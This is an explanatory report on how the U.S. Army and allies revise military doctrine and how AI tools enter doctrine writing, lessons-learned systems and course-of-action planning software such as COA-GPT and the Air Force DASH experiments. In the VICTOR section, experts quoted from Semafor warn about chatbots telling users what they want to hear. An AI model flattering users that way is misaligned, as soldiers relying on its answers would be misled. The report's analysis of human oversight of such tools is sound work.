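# Human control over military doctrine and decision procedures that are revised with AI

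## What military doctrine is and how it is revised

Military doctrine is an armed force's official, published guidance on how it fights. It ranges from broad principles, such as giving every operation a clear objective, to the exact format of a radio request for medical evacuation. Officers study it, staffs plan with it, and units that have never worked together rely on it to understand one another's orders. Armed forces keep revising it because enemies, equipment and organizations change.

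Doctrine writers now use AI to search reports and improve drafts, and AI planning software draws on doctrine when it proposes what a commander should do. Units report the results of the commander's decisions, and those reports shape the next revision of doctrine. If AI contributes to both the doctrine and the decisions based on it, practice could gradually change in ways no commander intended. How serious that danger is depends a good deal on how doctrine and decision-making work without AI. The U.S. Army is the most convenient example because it publishes its general manuals openly.

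### The levels of doctrine

The U.S. Army's *Doctrine Primer* (2019) defines doctrine as "fundamental principles, with supporting tactics, techniques, procedures, and terms and symbols", for use in conducting operations. The Army adds that doctrine is "authoritative but requires judgment in application", and NATO's definition ends in nearly the same words. An officer who departs from doctrine for a good reason therefore usually breaks no rule.

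The most detailed level of doctrine, and the one the Army revises most often, consists of tactics, techniques and procedures, which soldiers call TTPs. A tactic is an arrangement of forces in relation to one another, such as an advance toward the enemy with a security force moving ahead of the main body. A technique is one way of doing a task, such as bounding overwatch, in which one group of soldiers moves while another watches, ready to fire. Tactics and techniques leave room for judgment, but a procedure is a set of steps that soldiers carry out in the same order every time, such as sending the nine-line message that requests a medical evacuation.

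Army manuals come in tiers. Army Doctrine Publications hold the principles, and the most general of these publications are called capstone manuals. Field manuals describe how the Army applies the principles, and Army Techniques Publications cover particular tasks. Where two publications conflict, the higher tier prevails. The tiers let the Army change a technique without revising the principles above it.

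Doctrine is distinct from concepts and local practices. A concept is a proposal about how the U.S. Army might fight, usually 5 to 15 years ahead, and it still has to pass tests. A local practice is something a unit has found to work. The Army does not count even a good local practice as a technique until the proper authority has authenticated it.

### Commander's intent and mission command

No manual can foresee a particular battle, so a commander writes a statement of intent, which the U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019) defines as a "clear and concise expression of the purpose of the operation" and of the end state that the commander wants. The statement lets subordinates keep acting sensibly, without further orders, when the plan fails. Under mission command, the Army's name for the style of command based on such statements, the commander sets out what to achieve and why, and subordinates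 decide how. This approach is based on the view that nobody at headquarters knows enough, or has enough time, to make every important decision in combat.

The Army's example is a letter that Ulysses S. Grant, who commanded the Union armies, wrote to his subordinate William T. Sherman in April 1864. Grant told Sherman to move against Joseph Johnston's Confederate army, "to break it up", and then to push as far as he could into enemy country and damage its resources for war. Grant offered no plan of campaign. He wrote that he would "leave you free to execute it in your own way", but asked to see Sherman's plan as early as possible. Sherman's reply, dated six days later, let Grant check whether Sherman had understood him, because it restated the purpose in Sherman's own words and added that he would keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant.

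An intent statement should be a brief paragraph that soldiers two levels down can remember. Commanders are supposed to write it themselves. The British field marshal William Slim recalled that dozens of orders went out in his name during the Second World War and that he wrote only the paragraph on intention in each. The U.S. Army also holds that commanders who delegate authority remain responsible for what their subordinates do with it.

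Such a short statement works only because doctrine supplies the details it leaves out. If every subordinate knows that a change in the main effort also changes the priorities for artillery and supply, the commander does not have to spell that out. A change in doctrine can therefore change how people respond to an order even if its wording stays the same.

### How the Army revises a manual

Revision starts with observations. Units record what worked in operations and training, the Center for Army Lessons Learned circulates the useful findings, and any reader can propose a correction on a standard form. Commanders sometimes ask for criticism directly. According to DVIDS's *TRADOC delivers new doctrine to equip junior leaders*, Lieutenant General James Rainey, then head of the Combined Arms Center, asked junior leaders what was missing from the catalogue of manuals. When an enemy starts to fight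 differently, the Army has to change its doctrine, often at once, but a better way to do a task has to bring enough improvement to justify retraining everyone.

According to the U.S. Army's *Army adapts doctrine force-wide, integrating drone lessons to achieve ‘drone dominance’* (2026), the Combined Arms Doctrine Directorate at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, typically handles doctrine on broad subjects, while the Centers of Excellence, which specialize in fields such as maneuver or artillery, work out the details. An older Army document describes the revision process. Officials identify a manual that needs revising, rank it against other needs and issue a directive for the project. Writers then do the research, circulate drafts, incorporate comments and submit the result for approval, after which the Army prints and distributes it.

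Circulating a draft for comment is called staffing. The U.S. Army's (2021) publishing regulation lets senior headquarters officials who have a stake in a publication concur or formally object. Approval comes next. The Administrative Assistant to the Secretary of the Army authenticates doctrine on the Secretary's behalf. According to the U.S. Army's *Doctrine Smart Book*, the Chief of Staff, the service's most senior officer, approves four publications at the top of the hierarchy. The Joint Chiefs of Staff use a similar sequence for the doctrine that all the services share, with stages for initiation, development, approval, maintenance and revision.

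Revising doctrine has usually taken years. Roosevelt reported in *New Army Doctrine Highlights Understanding Complexity* that the 2010 edition of the U.S. Army's planning manual took three. The Army's capstone manual on operations went through 22 editions between 1905 and 2019, or about one every five years, but the intervals varied widely. Sixteen years passed between the 1923 and 1939 editions, and five times a new edition followed in less than a year. The Army estimates that after publication the force often needs one to three years to understand a major change fully, and that the change can take up to five years to reach everyone.

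The Army defends this slowness on the grounds that it cannot gamble lives on speculation and that new ideas are hard to judge without real operations. But it is trying to move faster. With drones, it now gives soldiers the equipment first, then quickly updates the manuals based on their experience. *Army doctrine writers embrace AI to speed knowledge to the force* (Stenson, 2026) describes AI tools as another way to save time, with small gains so far.

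### Decision pathways

Doctrine also sets out how decisions are made. A decision pathway is the fixed procedure for turning information into a military decision. It specifies who or what gathers the information, proposes options, ranks them, approves one and reviews the result. The Army's standard pathway for a headquarters with a staff is the military decision-making process. The Lightning Press' *Military Decision-Making Process (MDMP)* lists its seven steps: receipt of the mission, mission analysis, course of action development, course of action analysis and war-gaming, comparison, approval, and orders production. A course of action is one candidate plan for carrying out the mission.

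Suppose a brigade receives an order to seize a river crossing. Its staff finds out where the enemy is, how deep the water is and how much bridging equipment has arrived. The commander gives an initial statement of intent to guide the planning. The staff then proposes several courses of action, such as a quick assault on the existing bridge or a night crossing upstream. Officers war-game each one by playing through the enemy's likely reactions move by move, then compare the results against criteria such as speed and expected losses. They recommend a plan. The commander approves it, changes it or sends it back, and the staff writes the order once a plan is approved.

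The commander and staff review the operation while it is under way and after it ends. In the 2010 edition of its planning manual, the U.S. Army described planning, preparation, execution and assessment as a continuous learning cycle with the commander at its center.

Before a commander decides on a plan, many smaller choices have already shaped the decision, including which reports to pass upward, which options to develop and which criteria to apply. The commander never sees a plan that nobody proposes. That is one reason why the U.S. Army's *Military Decision-Making Process*, a handbook from its lessons-learned center, warns that the process needs the commander's involvement and a staff that has mastered it. A decision-support system, meaning software that informs or recommends a decision that a person formally makes, is usually used for these earlier choices. It may therefore change which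 plans the commander can choose from, even if the same person still gives the approval.

### Language models and retrieval

Much of the AI that doctrine writers now use consists of language models, which are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers train a model on a very large body of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers until its predictions are good. The numbers then stay fixed until someone trains the model again. Without access to outside documents, a model contains no information about a manual published after its training, and it may reproduce an earlier one inaccurately.

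Retrieval is the usual way around this. The operators keep a store of documents, divided into passages. When a user asks a question, a search program finds the passages that best match it in wording or meaning and gives them to the model along with the question. The model then answers using those passages and what it learned in training. If the operators replace a document in the store, the next answer may be different, even though the model itself has not changed.

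Task & Purpose's *Your next Army Field Manual might be written with AI* describes databases that Army doctrine writers already have and that AI tools can search. The databases take in written reports from experts who follow the war in Ukraine and brief the Army weekly. The results can be no better than the text the tools find. In one case the article describes, an AI tool wrote a question for a doctrine test from an outdated manual, and the person preparing the test caught the mistake only because they knew the subject well. Either an old copy in a document store or old text from the model's training could produce such an error. An operator can quickly delete an old file, but can do much less about what a model learned in training.

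### The update cycle

The update cycle is the loop through which lessons from operations and exercises reach later decisions. Commanders make decisions, and their units report what happened. Doctrine writers use the reports to revise manuals, which takes months or years. The same reports also go into databases, where software can use them almost at once. New manuals are added to the databases when they appear, and the old ones should be removed. Planning software draws on these databases to propose courses of action, commanders choose among them, and their units report again.

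Written doctrine, the material that the AI software reads, and the AI model itself change at different rates. Written doctrine changes over years, though techniques change somewhat faster, and an official gives each change final approval. The documents and data that the software reads can change weekly or daily, whenever someone adds or removes a file. The model changes when its developer trains a new version and the military adopts it. The military typically adopts new versions months apart, and the Pentagon wants to shorten that interval. A new model may answer the same question differently even if the documents haven't changed.

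The doctrine in force, the documents a planning tool can read, and the model it runs on can therefore become inconsistent. The U.S. Army lists the need for soldiers to understand what it has rescinded as one of the burdens of any change in doctrine. Software creates a similar problem. If the Army withdraws a procedure, somebody has to remove the old text from the document store, and traces of it may remain in the model anyway. The approval that authenticates a manual covers only the manual. To reconstruct why a planning tool recommended a particular crossing on a particular day, an investigator would need to know which doctrine was in force, which documents the tool could read, and which model was running.

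### Drift and adaptation

Armies need to revise their doctrine, because an army that stopped would lose to one that continued. Human control depends on whether someone chose the change. Adaptation is a change in doctrine or procedure that an accountable person understood and approved. For example, when the Army revised its field manual on operations in March 2025, it added the imperative to "protect against constant observation", a response to drones that its officials could explain and defend. The change would still have been an adaptation if the advice had turned out to be poor, and the people who approved it could have answered for it.

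Drift is a cumulative departure from commanders' intent that no accountable person chose as a whole. Each step may have looked sensible, and somebody may even have approved each one, without anyone deciding on their combined effect.

Armies can drift even when software isn't involved, as the U.S. Army did with mission command. In 2012 the Army began using the term for a philosophy of command, a system, and a category of military tasks, and dropped the older term "command and control". The Army later said this had "unintentionally eroded" the importance of the idea that the term was meant to promote. In the U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command*, General Stephen Townsend, then head of the Training and Doctrine Command, conceded that many soldiers found mission command "confusing or insincere", and that some saw a wide gap between the doctrine and practice.

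The Army closed the gap in its written doctrine in 2019. According to the U.S. Army's *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine*, it listened to soldiers and senior leaders, then brought back the term "command and control" and gave mission command a single, narrower meaning. The Army had chosen the 2012 wording deliberately, so this is not a pure case of unintended change, but nobody had chosen the erosion that followed. The correction was an adaptation in the full sense. It came seven years after the original wording, because people in the force could compare what the manual described with what they saw in their own units.

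## How AI is used to write doctrine

The best-documented case of AI in doctrine writing is the U.S. Army's Combined Arms Doctrine Directorate at Fort Leavenworth. Its director, Richard Creed Jr., told Stenson that people had asked for years whether language models could speed up the work. When usable tools arrived, the directorate looked for staff who had tried AI in civilian life. Two of its officers, Lieutenant Colonel Scott McMahan and Major Matthew Martinez, drew up a plan to bring AI into every writer's job. The two fullest accounts of the result, both from 2026, rest on interviews with Creed and McMahan, who have an interest in presenting the program well but also described its failures.

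### Sources and tools

The writers draw on several sources. McMahan told Task & Purpose that he uses Army Vantage, the service's data platform, to review figures from exercises in which soldiers test new equipment and new kinds of unit. The AI tools can search the weekly reports on the war in Ukraine and hundreds of historical texts. Creed considers access to such material the basic measure of a tool's usefulness to his staff.

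The directorate began with CamoGPT, the Army's own chatbot. According to the U.S. Army's *Army Intelligence*, development started in fall 2023, soldiers first got the tool in spring 2024, and it later reached 75,000 users. Doctrine writers chose it because it was then the only tool with access to controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but is still restricted by the government. They have since moved to commercial models on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. Marine Corps Times' *Marines mandate servicewide AI training by year’s end* (2026) lists Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok among the models there.

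With that move, the writers changed which model they were querying, but neither Creed nor McMahan mentioned a record of which model they used for which passage. Without one, it would be hard to work out later why a manual stresses one lesson over another.

The directorate is also working with industry on a tool for Army doctrine writers. The directorate's leaders expect the Centers of Excellence to benefit most because they are often short of people and time. For the same reason, these centers will find it hardest to check what the tool produces.

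### What the writers ask AI to do

Finding patterns is the most consequential task. McMahan gives a tool 10, 20 or 30 reports and asks what is similar about them and "What is always the case here?" He may then have it search the manuals on tactics, techniques and procedures for ideas that match the pattern. In one example, he looked for ideas in the airspace control manual that would help illustrate a point about the operational framework, the Army's scheme for describing how a force fits together on the battlefield. He drafts language from the results and takes it to subject experts. AI therefore has some influence on the substance of doctrine, because it helps determine which observations the writer treats as general lessons.

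Writers also search for historical examples that illustrate a doctrinal point. The directorate built a tool inside Vantage that looks through its collection of texts for them. This search could once take days, especially for a new author.

Drafting is a smaller part of the work than one might expect. McMahan uses AI to get past a blank page. He once gave a tool some early thoughts on an idea that needed more substance, and it returned three paragraphs. The writers kept one sentence, which he thought was very good. He also asks for prose at a 12th-grade reading level or in a more approachable tone. Other tools correct grammar, which leaves the directorate's overworked editors more time for difficult problems.

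McMahan does not want AI to "write the books", and compares it to a keen young officer who may not know everything but can save a colleague some effort. The comparison is a sensible guide to how far to trust a draft, but it does not hold when the draft leaves something out. A young officer who skipped six reports can explain why, and a superior can hold the officer to that explanation. A language model asked the same question generates a plausible answer that may have little to do with how it produced the summary.

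### Errors, safeguards and gains

The most common error McMahan and his colleagues see is an invented source. A model might cite an article by a Colonel Jones in a 1994 issue of *Military Review*, an Army journal, and the writers would find that it doesn't exist. Models also confuse one source with another. The test question based on an outdated manual was a more troublesome mistake because the manual was real.

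The main safeguard is human review. Creed's rule is that people "will review every line of what an LLM produces for accuracy", and McMahan said, "I'm paid to check it." The Center for Army Lessons Learned similarly advises users of CamoGPT and of NIPRGPT, an Air Force chatbot, to have an expert on the subject validate the answers.

To support the review, the directorate trains everyone on its staff in the basic use of approved tools. It also plans to give each doctrine division one specialist, whom it calls a "master gunner" after the Army's gunnery experts. Creed likened this to teaching every soldier first aid while assigning a medic to each platoon. The course for new doctrine writers now also covers AI.

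All of this depends on the reviewers' knowledge. Doctrine writers are not necessarily experts in every subject they write about, as Task & Purpose points out, so McMahan takes his drafts to people who are. Creed likewise said that line-by-line review works only if "your people know their business". It takes experiments, not interviews, to establish how often reviewers miss something.

So far the writers report only modest gains. McMahan hopes that even "shaving at the margins" will eventually get doctrine to soldiers sooner, but neither he nor Creed gave a figure for time saved on a whole manual. Training developers describe a much larger effect. Joint Knowledge Online, which provides online courses across the U.S. armed forces, reported in *Building Better, Faster* (2026) that it can produce the first draft of a course in hours, where the outline and initial content used to take weeks. The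 gains are probably smaller for doctrine because a manual still has to go through staffing and approval, which a quicker first draft does little to shorten.

### What line-by-line review can miss

A reviewer who reads every line of a draft is well placed to catch false statements. The reviewer can look for an article that the draft cites, and an expert will probably notice if it gives the wrong range for a radio. But if the tool left out a relevant report, reading the draft may not reveal the omission.

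Suppose a writer gives an AI tool 30 reports on how brigades protected their command posts from drones. The tool writes a paragraph stating that brigades survived by moving their command posts every few hours, and cites four reports. All four exist and support the sentence. But 18 of the 30 reports came from a single exercise, and five others described command posts that drones found because they were moving. A reviewer who checks each line against its citation will approve the paragraph. To find the problem, the reviewer would have to read the reports that the paragraph doesn't cite, and reading all 30 would use up much of the time the tool had saved.

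An answer to McMahan's question about what is "always" the case is especially hard to check this way. Four reports can show that something happened four times, but to check a claim about all 30, someone has to look for exceptions. Even a pattern that holds in every report may not hold across the Army, since the units or exercises that produce the reports may not be typical.

NATO's experience with a similar tool is some evidence that these gaps are real. The alliance's Joint Analysis and Lessons Learned Centre (JALLC) in Portugal has built a prototype that answers questions using NATO's online store of reports and lessons. One of the centre's officers had spent about a month searching that store and writing a short analysis of logistics. The prototype returns an initial summary with citations in seconds. JALLC's *The Explorer* (2025) notes that coverage can be "very hit or miss depending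 on the topic", because the tool can find only what someone has submitted. The tool also searches a copy of the store, so it misses lessons added since the last update.

The centre's staff asked the prototype, for fun, whether NATO should operate battleships. It answered that the sources held no specific information about operating them, but that NATO should do so if they added to the alliance's capabilities and formed part of a cooperative effort. A reviewer would struggle to mark any line as false, yet the answer is useless as advice. The centre compared it to something a politician might say. One joke question cannot show how often this happens, but it shows that a tool can fill a gap in the records with general statements that pass a check for accuracy.

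The prototype's answers also depend on its "temperature" setting, which governs how freely the model chooses its words. At a low setting, the answers stay close to the wording of the sources. A higher setting can bring in a broader view, but the centre found that the answer may then stray into different and more generic topics. Two analysts who ask the same question at different settings could therefore draw different lessons.

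Simplifying a text can also shift its emphasis. In Army doctrine, to seize a bridge is to take it by force, and to secure it is to keep the enemy from damaging or destroying it, but the two words may look interchangeable to a general reader. A rewrite that drops "when the situation permits" from a sentence about moving a command post turns a judgment into something closer to a rule. The new sentence may be clear and grammatical, so a reviewer has to compare it with the old one to see what has changed.

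Doctrine writers already worry about misleading wording when no AI is involved. The LeMay Center's *Part II-Inside the Engine Room* (2026), a rather dramatized account from the Air Force's doctrine organization, depicts writers reading a projected sentence aloud and arguing over its nouns and verbs. A senior colleague warns that the sentence will mislead people in combat if they misunderstand it.

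Human writers also overlook reports, generalize from too few cases and pick the historical example that suits their argument. AI might help by finding a report that a tired officer would have skipped. But a writer who has read only the summary, rather than all 30 reports, does not know what the draft leaves out. If many writers use the same tool, the same omission could appear in several manuals. These concerns are inferences from how the tools work. Neither Creed nor McMahan described a published manual that had gone wrong in this way.

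### AI in lessons-learned work and training

AI can affect the evidence before a doctrine writer sees it. The Center for Army Lessons Learned runs Quick-Fire, a system that collects observations from exercises and operations and is now part of Army Vantage. *Transforming Lessons Learned* (Hillner, 2024), a web page the Army has evidently updated since, describes the system as of mid-2025. Its generative AI combines observations with doctrine and outside documents, answers questions in ordinary language and links its answers to sources. It can also generate executive summaries and after-action reports, in which units record what happened and what they should change.

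Hillner also listed the center's plans for fiscal year 2026, which were to add reports from the observers who watch units at the Army's combat training centers and to use machine learning to identify operational patterns and recommend solutions. The machine learning plan was modeled partly on the recommendation engines and fraud detectors that businesses use. If those plans go ahead, a writer who asks AI what 30 reports have in common may be comparing documents that AI has already condensed. To find out what the first round of summarizing left out, someone would have to check the draft against the original observations as well as those documents.

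VICTOR, a newer U.S. Army system, takes in soldiers' own advice. The Army's *US Army Combined Arms Command advances AI-powered knowledge platform, VICTOR* presents it as a way to put doctrine and lessons learned in one place that soldiers can reach from a phone. According to International Business Times UK, soldiers post questions and observations in a forum, and a chatbot, VictorBot, combines the posts into an answer and cites the threads it used. ExecutiveGov reported that a pilot group was testing VICTOR before a force-wide launch planned for fall 2026.

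Those citations let a soldier trace a tip to the unit that offered it. But a forum post describes a local practice at most, and an answer that combines it with official doctrine could make the two look equally authoritative. Experts quoted in Semafor's *The US Army is developing its own chatbot* (2026) worried that chatbots' tendency to tell users what they want to hear could be dangerous in combat.

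Records written by people are not a dependable standard either. *A vision on the potential of AI in human expert input* (de Boer, Eden and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from NATO, the Netherlands and the U.S. Navy, examines how NATO staff enter and label lessons. It concludes that current methods do not ensure the quality the process needs, and explores whether AI could assist or replace people in those tasks. If a careless label hides a report from every later search, better labels could improve doctrine more than better drafting would. However, the paper is about possible future uses of AI. Replacing people at this stage would remove one of the few points where someone reads each observation as it comes in.

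JALLC has continued to use AI. In May 2026 it briefed a NATO strategy group on how it was developing and using AI for analysis and reporting, and presented some recent work that had relied on AI.

AI also has a role after doctrine is published. Changing a manual means changing many courses, and *Training Developer Feedback on AI for Revision of Content (ARC)* (Nye, Ambite and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the Army has accumulated several hundred person-years of such updates. The tool it describes uses AI to analyze doctrine alongside training documents and help developers revise the courses. That could keep soldiers from learning outdated procedures, but it would also carry errors in a manual into lessons more quickly. Some units put doctrine into software themselves. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that one brigade gave each staff section its own chatbot trained on doctrine but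 did not use AI to develop courses of action.

### Drone doctrine and "How the Army Fights"

The speed of the Army's recent revisions does not by itself show that AI is writing them. The U.S. Army's account of its drone doctrine describes people setting the direction and does not mention AI. Creed said that most of the previous year's effort had gone into issuing drones and learning to use them, and that as units gained expertise, his writers could better judge what to put in doctrine.

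The changes affect several levels of doctrine. Under the March 2025 edition of the field manual on operations, units are to make contact with the enemy through "sensors, unmanned systems, or the smallest element possible", so that a drone is exposed first rather than a company of soldiers. The edition also added examples from the war in Ukraine. In March 2026 the Maneuver Center of Excellence was finishing a publication on small-drone tactics, and the Fires Center of Excellence was revising one on defeating small drones. The Army was also revising the tasks it teaches individual soldiers and expanding the material on enemy drones in its intelligence manual.

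Doctrine publications can influence those above them in the hierarchy as well as those below. Creed said that his staff reexamines the broader field manuals when new techniques publications come out. An error in a techniques publication could therefore affect the principles in a field manual, although the manual's writers have a chance to reject it first.

Senior leaders also set direction. The U.S. Army published *How the Army Fights* (2026) in October under the name of General Christopher LaNeve, the Vice Chief of Staff. It organizes land power into four elements: Convergence, Strike, Close Battle and Endurance. *Disrupt, Strike, Assault and Endure* (Peck, 2026) summarizes the 46-page guide as disrupting the enemy's command, hitting enemy forces with firepower, completing the attack with ground troops and withstanding the enemy's response. The guide focuses on the operational and strategic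 levels of war (campaigns and national aims rather than single battles), but LaNeve's office expects it to affect how tactical units fight.

In the foreword, LaNeve argued that the Army had built lethal tactical formations and now had to give the operational level more weight. He told the whole Army to reinforce this approach in its training, education and doctrine. The shift in emphasis is large, but a named general chose, explained and dated it. Writers who update the manuals to reflect it may use AI to find passages to change, and they and their reviewers can compare each draft with what LaNeve wrote.

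### Other services and countries

Much less public information is available about other armed forces. The LeMay Center describes a process in which the Air Force identifies a gap, analyzes a proposed change, sends out drafts, settles the comments and puts the text through legal and public affairs reviews. The description does not mention AI, but it was meant to interest airmen in doctrine and could easily have left out the software. Unlike the Army, the Air Force treats tactics, techniques and procedures as separate from doctrine because they change so quickly. Using AI to help write Air Force tactics would therefore not count as using it to write doctrine under the service's own definition.

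The U.S. Air Force's *New artificial intelligence doctrine guides future warfighting* announced a doctrine note on how to use AI across the service's missions. For *Air Force Doctrine 2035*, an 11-month project on disruptive technologies, the LeMay Center planned an April 2026 wargame in which warfighters, technologists and strategists would help inform future doctrine. Neither the note nor the wargame is evidence that the Air Force uses AI to draft doctrine. Air Force Captain Jonathan Nicholson considered the risks of language models more generally in a 2025 paper that Air University summarizes. He favored retrieval as a way to keep models current but wanted wide-scale deployment to wait for more research.

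The U.S. Marine Corps' *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* established GenAI.mil as the service's platform for generative AI. A summary of that message by Semper Admin (2026) includes an instruction for units to confirm that Marines verify AI output before using it in official products. The Marine Corps also ordered every Marine to take a basic AI course by the end of 2026. Doctrine manuals are official products, so the verification rule presumably covers them, but it does not show that Marine doctrine writers use the tools.

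NATO comes closer to the Army's practice. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes AI CLAIRE, an emerging tool that searches internal and public sources by meaning for the custodians of NATO's standards and doctrine. The command expects it to simplify updates, but gives no example of a publication revised with it. Britain helps write NATO doctrine, so the tool could affect publications that British forces use. NATO's use of it would be little evidence of how Britain writes its national manuals.

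MP-IDSA's *Generative AI and Military Applications* cites reports that China's armed forces have used models from the domestic company DeepSeek in hospitals and in training programs for soldiers. These low-risk settings may serve as trials for wider military use, but training soldiers with a model is different from using it to write doctrine.

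## How doctrine and AI recommendations enter military decisions

Doctrine influences an operation through its planners, who have learned the doctrine or know where to look it up. Developers can also build doctrine into planning software that proposes courses of action. Most such programs are still experiments or designs, but researchers have published enough detail to trace a recommendation from the order that prompts it to the commander who accepts it.

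In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) describe a tool they built at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory around GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model that is now several generations old. They tested it on a river crossing in a modified version of the video game *StarCraft II*. In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, Park, Shim and Kim (2026) propose a design for a larger system that would take a headquarters from receiving an order to choosing a plan, but they have not presented a working tool. The three work at South Korea's defense ministry, Inha University and the country's defense research agency.

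### Entering the mission

The user of COA-GPT first describes the mission. In the test, the researchers did this in one sentence, telling the model to move the force across the river by several bridges, destroy all the enemy and seize a point in the far corner of the map. They also supplied the coordinates of four bridges and listed the type and position of every unit on both sides.

These inputs limited the plans before the model wrote a word. No plan could use a ford, because nobody had entered one. The list gave the exact positions of all 17 enemy units, which a real headquarters would rarely know. And the mission sentence contained an end state but no purpose. A staff that wants a hill because it overlooks a supply road can find another way to block the road if the attack fails, but the model had no such reason to work from. (Some researchers propose encoding a commander's intent in software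 more fully.)

In the South Korean design, a language model would read the order from higher headquarters and extract the assigned tasks and the intent of the commanders one and two levels up. It would also infer unstated tasks, such as securing the route to an objective. If the model missed a task, none of the later plans would cover it, and the commander would have to notice the gap in otherwise finished plans. Park and colleagues want more precision at this stage than at any other, since a mistake here makes a flawed plan much more likely.

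### Building in doctrine

COA-GPT's doctrine consists of a few sentences that the researchers pasted into the instructions sent with every request. The sentences name six forms of maneuver, including envelopment and frontal attack, along with four offensive tasks and three defensive ones, but don't define any of them. The model has to rely on its training for the meaning of "envelopment". If the Army changed its definition, the sentences would still be accurate, but the tool would keep using the old meaning.

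The instructions also contain the usual tests of a course of action. A plan must be feasible with the time and resources available, acceptable in its balance of advantages and drawbacks, suitable for the mission, and distinguishable from the other plans. COA-GPT asks the model to explain why each plan passes, so the same model writes both the plan and the argument for it.

With retrieval, the developers would instead decide how many passages from the manuals to include, and the wording of the request would affect which passages were selected. A search for "river crossing" might return five passages on deliberate crossings, where a force stops to build up on the near bank, and miss the one on crossing quickly before the enemy can react. As with a drafted manual, a reader would not discover the omission by checking the citations, even if they were all accurate.

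Park and colleagues propose training doctrine, including the enemy's, into the model itself. In their example, enemy doctrine puts command posts on high ground along the main axis of attack and artillery on the reverse slopes of hills. The system would fit this template to the actual terrain, add the units that scouts and sensors have found, and estimate where the rest must be. The map would show observed units in solid lines and estimated ones in dashed lines. This distinction is a good safeguard for a person reading the map, but the simulation that later tests each plan uses the same map. If the enemy had moved its command posts off the hilltops to hide from drones, every result could be wrong in the same direction. Correcting the template would require retraining the model.

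### Generating the options

Each COA-GPT plan commands every friendly unit either to move to a point and fight whatever it meets on the way, or to attack a particular enemy unit. The tool has no command designed for area defense or retrograde (an organized movement away from the enemy), though the pasted doctrine mentions both, and it has none for holding a unit in reserve. A commander who sees several plans without a reserve might conclude that a reserve was a bad idea, even though the software had no straightforward way to propose one.

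There are too many possible courses of action for an AI to generate them all, so Park and colleagues' claim that current AI can do this if it has data on routes, enemy positions and friendly forces can't be literally true. If a planner with COA-GPT's 16 friendly units decides only which of the four bridges each unit will use, there are already 4 to the power of 16 combinations, or about 4.3 billion, even before considering timing or targets. A program has to discard nearly all of them or never construct them. Human staffs do the same and usually develop only a handful of plans, but they can recall what they rejected, while a program keeps no record unless its developers make it do so.

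### Scoring the options

COA-GPT's simulation awards 10 points for each friendly unit that crosses a bridge and 10 for each enemy unit destroyed. It subtracts 10 for each friendly unit lost and 10 for each retreat back across a bridge. The published scoring list includes no points for seizing the objective, although that was the last task in the mission statement.

These point values can change which plan scores higher. Suppose that under plan A ten units cross, destroy 12 enemy units and lose eight of their own. The score is 100 plus 120 minus 80, or 140. Under plan B only six units cross, destroying ten enemy units and losing two, and the score is 60 plus 100 minus 20, which is also 140. If the penalty for a lost unit were 20 points instead of 10, plan A would score 60 and plan B 120. Deciding how many casualties a crossing is worth is about as serious a judgment as a commander makes. Here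 a programmer had made it before the mission began, perhaps without thinking of it in those terms.

The researchers generated five plans with each version of COA-GPT and simulated each plan ten times. Even without human feedback, the text-only version scored higher on average than the earlier AI systems they compared it with. The best version, which had human feedback, came within 3.4% of a human expert's average. But friendly forces lost more units under COA-GPT's plans than under the other methods. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this was because each unit kept its first order until the battle ended, while the expert could redirect units throughout with a mouse and keyboard. The enemy also posed little challenge, since the game's built-in AI mostly sent its units to fixed positions at the crossings and waited.

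The South Korean design would compare plans on probability of success, expected damage and reliability. Park and colleagues describe balancing these factors, but in their final architecture the system selects the plan most likely to succeed and examines its strengths and weaknesses afterward. The design also tests friendly plans against only the most likely enemy response, so it could select a plan even if a less likely response would destroy the friendly force.

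One remedy is to let the staff change the weights. *Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024) presents a vision of future Army planning, with COA-GPT as its near-term example. In that vision, staff officers could increase the importance of an objective or the penalty for endangering soldiers. This would return the judgment to people with the authority to make it, but only if they know the current weights.

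### The ranked list and the choice

AI tools can also produce more options than anyone can read under time pressure, so the order in which the options appear largely determines which ones get attention. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that in a July 2025 Air Force experiment, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind the experiment, said the machines could rank the options by the commander's intent and the changing situation, but he did not explain how they had turned intent into a ranking.

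The Air Force distinguishes two roles for the person who gives final approval. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Ohlund described a human in the loop as someone who takes part in building the decision. A human on the loop makes the final decisions after a computer has made and ranked all the recommendations. The formal approval is the same in both roles, but a commander who helped build the options has a much better idea of what else was possible.

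COA-GPT lets its user correct its plans. In the tests, the researchers first told it to send both aviation units against the enemy's aviation, then to have only the scout unit take one of the bridges and to split most of the remaining force into two groups. The model revised the plan each time, and the scores improved. Since the researchers used the same two instructions throughout, the result shows that the tool can follow a correction from someone who already knows what to ask for. The researchers ran the full simulation only after a person had approved the plan, whereas the Army's standard process puts war-gaming before approval so that the commander knows roughly what losses a plan may involve.

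### The DASH experiments

The July 2025 experiment was the second in a series called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Air Force planners have divided command and control into 52 choices, and each DASH in 2025 dealt with one of them. For DASH 2, it was picking the best available weapon for a target. Six companies and one Air Force team watched battle managers, the airmen who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation, make this choice without AI. The seven teams then had two weeks to build tools to help them.

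The U.S. Department of War reported that the software's accuracy was on par with human performance. But Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the project, told reporters that some of the AI's plans would not have worked. People had produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, he said, and the AI ten in about eight seconds (Breaking Defense, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025). His example in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* was a plan that paired a target with an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather. An expert on the weapon would catch this, but the plan might look complete to anyone else. According to Ohlund, fixing a single algorithm would have raised one company's share of valid recommendations from about 70% to more than 90%.

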